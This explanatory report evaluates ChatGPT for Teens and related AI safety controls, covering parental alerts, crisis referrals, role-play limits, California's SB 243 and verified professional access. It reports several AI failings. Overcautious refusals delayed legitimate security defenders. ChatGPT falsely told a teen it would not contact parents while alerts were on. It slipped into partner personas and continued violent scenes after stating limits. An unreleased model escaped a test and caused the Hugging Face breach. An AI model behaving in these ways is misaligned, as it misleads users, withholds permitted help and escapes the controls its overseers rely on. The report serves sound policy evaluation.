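In August 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a set of protections it applies automatically to accounts it believes belong to people aged 13 to 17. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes safeguards on sensitive content, reminders to take breaks and new controls for parents. A parent who links an account to their teenager's can set Quiet Hours, when the product is unavailable, and receive alerts about conversations that suggest serious danger, but can't read the conversations.

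These controls monitor a lot but reach few families, because the teenager has to agree to the link and can end it at any time. Torney and Radesky argue in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, based on experience with social media, that parental controls don't help most families, who don't understand or adopt them.

The alerts did badly in tests. Testers from the Youth AI Safety Institute used more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent to play teenagers who spoke explicitly about suicide, self-harm or an eating disorder. The conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour, and no parent account received an alert. During weeks of other testing, the researchers received four alerts. The two sent before the August launch came three hours and three days after the first serious disclosure, and the two sent after the launch came within an hour.

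The institute concludes that alerts depend on an account's history rather than on how serious a message is. OpenAI says instead that alerts start working only about three hours after the accounts are linked, and that much of the test took place before then. The institute found that some of its accounts had passed the three-hour mark and still produced no alerts, but it doesn't say how many. Since the accounts that did produce alerts were weeks old, the test can't distinguish the effect of a long history from that of a long-established link. Under either explanation, a parent who links the accounts because of an immediate worry may get no alert that night. OpenAI added the delay to its help page only after the institute's review.

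A faster alert isn't always better. The institute praises some mental health apps for teenagers that phoned a parent or guardian within 15 minutes of a disclosure. But one of the teenagers it invented, a 14-year-old, lived with an abusive father, and alerting him could put the child in more danger. A product therefore needs some way to reach a different adult. It also needs to describe its alerts accurately. In one test, ChatGPT told a teenager that it wouldn't contact their parents, although alerts were switched on.

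Quiet Hours blocked the product as promised, but a teenager could get round them by changing a setting on their own device. Study Hours, which start new chats in a tutoring mode, were even easier to leave. OpenAI told Fried that it had intentionally designed Study Hours as a flexible default. That is reasonable for homework, provided parents know that teenagers can leave the tutoring mode.

### Crisis messages

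A crisis message appears in response to what a person has disclosed, so it doesn't depend on a linked parent account or a correct age. It places little burden on the user, who can ignore it.

The institute had three child and adolescent psychiatrists review 390 prompts about mental health and choose the 201 that should be answered with a crisis resource. Testers sent those 201 prompts from accounts registered to 13-year-olds, before and after the launch of ChatGPT for Teens.

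| What ChatGPT's reply included | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| A crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Referral to a particular kind of professional | 68% | 58% |
| Any hotline, professional or medical resource | 77% | 74% |
| Advice to tell a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| Urgent wording, such as "right now" | 88% | 78% |

The most quoted finding, that ChatGPT missed more than one in four warranted referrals, reflects a referral rate of 74%. That rate had changed by only three percentage points, or about six prompts, since before the launch. The fall in hotline referrals is more convincing, and it was concentrated in a few subjects. The hotline referral rate fell from 63% to 3% for depression and from 88% to 77% for suicide and self-harm, where a hotline matters most, but it rose from 4% to 58% for substance use. The institute acknowledges that OpenAI may have changed the underlying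 model between the two rounds, so the new teenage settings may not be the cause.

OpenAI answered that its larger-scale data showed more hotline messages reaching users under 18 in the same period. Both findings could be true. The number of messages can rise because more teenagers are in distress, or because the product shows hotline messages to people who don't need them. ChatGPT offered a crisis resource for 27 of 30 prompts about attention deficit disorder, though the psychiatrists judged that none of the prompts called for one. Teenagers who see many needless referrals may get used to dismissing them, even when they need help.

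The replies also contained fewer questions after the launch, a change that got less attention but may be more serious. Before the launch, nearly every reply to the 201 prompts contained a question, often one that checked whether the person was in immediate danger. Afterwards, only 13% did. Without such questions, the product has less information for deciding whether to send an alert or treat the situation as an emergency.

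Clinicians judged much of the advice sound. ChatGPT generally gave no methods of self-harm or plans for restricting food, even when some of the simulated teenagers repeated a refused request and gave an innocent reason for it. The Center for Countering Digital Hate got much worse results with its teenage accounts in 2025, although it used different prompts. ChatGPT's main weakness is now failing to bring in someone who can help, rather than giving out harmful details.

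Human reviewers could read only a small share of the most worrying conversations. Roughly one million ChatGPT users a week show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and spending five minutes on each would take about 2,000 full-time reviewers. Human review is therefore more practical for decisions that affect someone outside the chat, such as whether to alert a parent, than for ordinary replies.

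### Limits on role-play and friendship

OpenAI's rules for under-18s prohibit romantic, sexual and violent role-play in the first person, even when it isn't graphic. They also bar the model from using romantic language, encouraging emotional dependence or implying that it has feelings. These restrictions block some harmless scenes, but preventing a romance from starting removes the need to judge later whether it has become harmful.

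In the test, ChatGPT refused every request for romantic or sexual role-play. It was less consistent when a user spoke to it as though they were already a couple, and sometimes answered as the partner. With violent scenes, it occasionally stated the limit and then continued the story. A chat model can therefore adopt a persona gradually in response to the user's tone, without any request that a filter would detect.

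The testers detected little effect from the rule against implying feelings. When they repeated 168 prompts about friendship and growing up, most of the answers were functionally the same as before the launch. Told that a teenager's friends thought the teenager talked to it too much, ChatGPT replied both times that the teenager didn't have to stop. It reliably suggested a trusted adult when testers described a risk from another person, but rarely when the risk was the teenager's attachment to ChatGPT.

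Character.AI's ban on open-ended chats for under-18s goes further. The company had previously kept teenagers on the service with extra guardrails, which testers found easy to get round, according to *New report finds AI companion chatbots ‘failing the most basic tests’*. A ban removes the need to judge each scene, but it depends entirely on the age check.

Other companies have not clearly done better. Common Sense Media rated Google's Gemini with teen protections "high risk" and Meta AI "unacceptable risk". TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* reports that in August 2026 a New Mexico court ordered Meta to overhaul its safeguards for teenagers on Facebook and Instagram, including those involving AI chatbots.

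### What California requires

California enacted SB 243, its law on companion chatbots, in October 2025. Operators must tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human. They must also maintain a protocol to keep the chatbot from encouraging suicide or self-harm, refer users who express thoughts of either to a crisis service, and publish the details of the protocol.

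Operators have extra duties toward "a user that the operator knows is a minor", according to LegiScan's *Bill Text*. They must tell these users that they are talking to an AI, remind them at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit material. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* adds that operators must warn that companion chatbots may not suit minors. People harmed by a violation can sue, according to the law firm Bass, Berry & Sims.

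The word "knows" may be the law's weak point, because a company that makes little effort to learn its users' ages could have fewer duties. The age test of ChatGPT shows that the word is hard to apply. If a chatbot's reply describes the user as 13 but the age on the account is 19, a court might have to decide whether the company knew the user's age.

In nearly 2,000 prompts on ChatGPT for Teens, testers saw only two break reminders, both in single chats of more than 150 messages. They saw none in three-hour sessions split across several chats. Whatever SB 243 requires of a general assistant like ChatGPT, a reminder that restarts with each new chat doesn't reliably track how long a teenager has been using the product.

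From July 2027, operators must report each year to California's Office of Suicide Prevention on their protocols and on how many crisis referrals they made. The law firm ZwillGen notes that operators must measure suicidal thoughts with evidence-based methods, so a simple keyword filter probably won't be enough. But a count of referrals leaves out the people who needed one and didn't get it, and a company could raise its count by referring everyone. An earlier version of the bill required outside audits, which could have measured those missed cases. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, amendments replaced the audits with self-reporting, and some supporters dropped their support as a result.

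*California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom signed further bills in September 2026, including limits on chatbot sessions. The new laws also penalise technology companies for harm to children, according to Education Week's *New California Laws Aim to Protect Kids From Social Media* (2026). An advantage of penalising harm over requiring a list of features is that a company can't comply by adding a reminder nobody sees.

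### Verified access for professionals

Some legitimate work needs what the filters block. To make a live vaccine, scientists have to grow the pathogen it protects against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic parts of snake venom. Anthropic gives both examples to explain why its classifiers can't reliably separate research from weapons work. It adds that capable attackers know how to make a dangerous task look like ordinary science.

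With verified access, providers decide what to allow based on who the user is rather than what the prompt says. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives approved professionals versions of its Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with more permissive safeguards for biology. In cybersecurity, the company has limited its Mythos models to trusted organisations. OpenAI vets biology organisations in a similar way, and its new tools for child-abuse investigators depend on the authorisation of the investigator's agency.

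An access check is more useful than a claim of permission typed into the chat only if it verifies something without relying on the user's word, such as an identity, an employer or a project that needs the restricted help. Once honest professionals can get that help by passing such a check, a model can give typed claims less weight without cutting off the people who make them truthfully.

An identity check can't verify what someone intends. Anthropic cites a US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain chemical or biological weapons programmes, and scientists in those programmes may have excellent credentials. An approved account is also more valuable to steal than an ordinary one. Approval should therefore relax only the filters on a professional's own subject, and the company should continue its monitoring.

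Approval takes time and paperwork, which a large laboratory can handle more easily than a student or an independent researcher. Time matters even more to people defending a network during an attack. Bianco (2026) argues in *The safety penalty* that every refusal forces an analyst to do the work by hand while the attacker uses a model without those limits. Bianco's main example is the Hugging Face breach, which began when an unreleased OpenAI model escaped from a test that OpenAI was running with the model's guardrails removed. After its usual model refused to help, Hugging Face lost time switching to GLM-5.2, an open Chinese model.

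The complaint is justified and the example is strong, because Hugging Face had every right to examine its own systems. Bianco's recommendation to keep a fallback model or use one that never refuses is less clearly right, because a dishonest employee or an intruder could also use an unrestricted model inside a company. Verified access could solve much of the problem if approval were in place before the emergency and covered forensic work by default. A programme that takes applications during business hours would not have helped Hugging Face that week. Bianco's advice to track how often a model refuses legitimate security work is useful in either case, since it would reveal the problem before an incident.

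The table covers the controls as companies now run them.

| Control | Whom it protects | Whom it restricts | Whom it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usage limits and counts of refusals | The public, from long automated searches | Heavy users, and people whose harmless work filters often block | Anyone whose rewording works within a few tries, and attackers with many accounts |
| Warnings and suspensions | Potential victims, and users who stop when warned | Wrongly flagged users, including survivors who describe abuse | People who open a new account or move to an open model |
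| Age prediction and checks | Teenagers whom the system identifies | Adults it takes for teenagers | Teenagers on adult accounts, at least for the first days |
| Parental controls and alerts | Teenagers with linked accounts and a parent who can help | Teenagers who need privacy from a parent | Teenagers without a linked parent, or with a very recent link |
| Limits on role-play | Teenagers drawn into romantic or violent scenes | Teenagers writing harmless fiction | Teenagers who grow attached through ordinary friendly talk |
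| Crisis messages | People who disclose distress, whatever their age | Hardly anyone, though needless referrals teach people to ignore them | People who hide their distress, or whose distress the model fails to recognise |
| Verified access | Approved professionals, and the public if filters stay strict for everyone else | Students, independent researchers and defenders without prior approval | Approved people with harmful aims |
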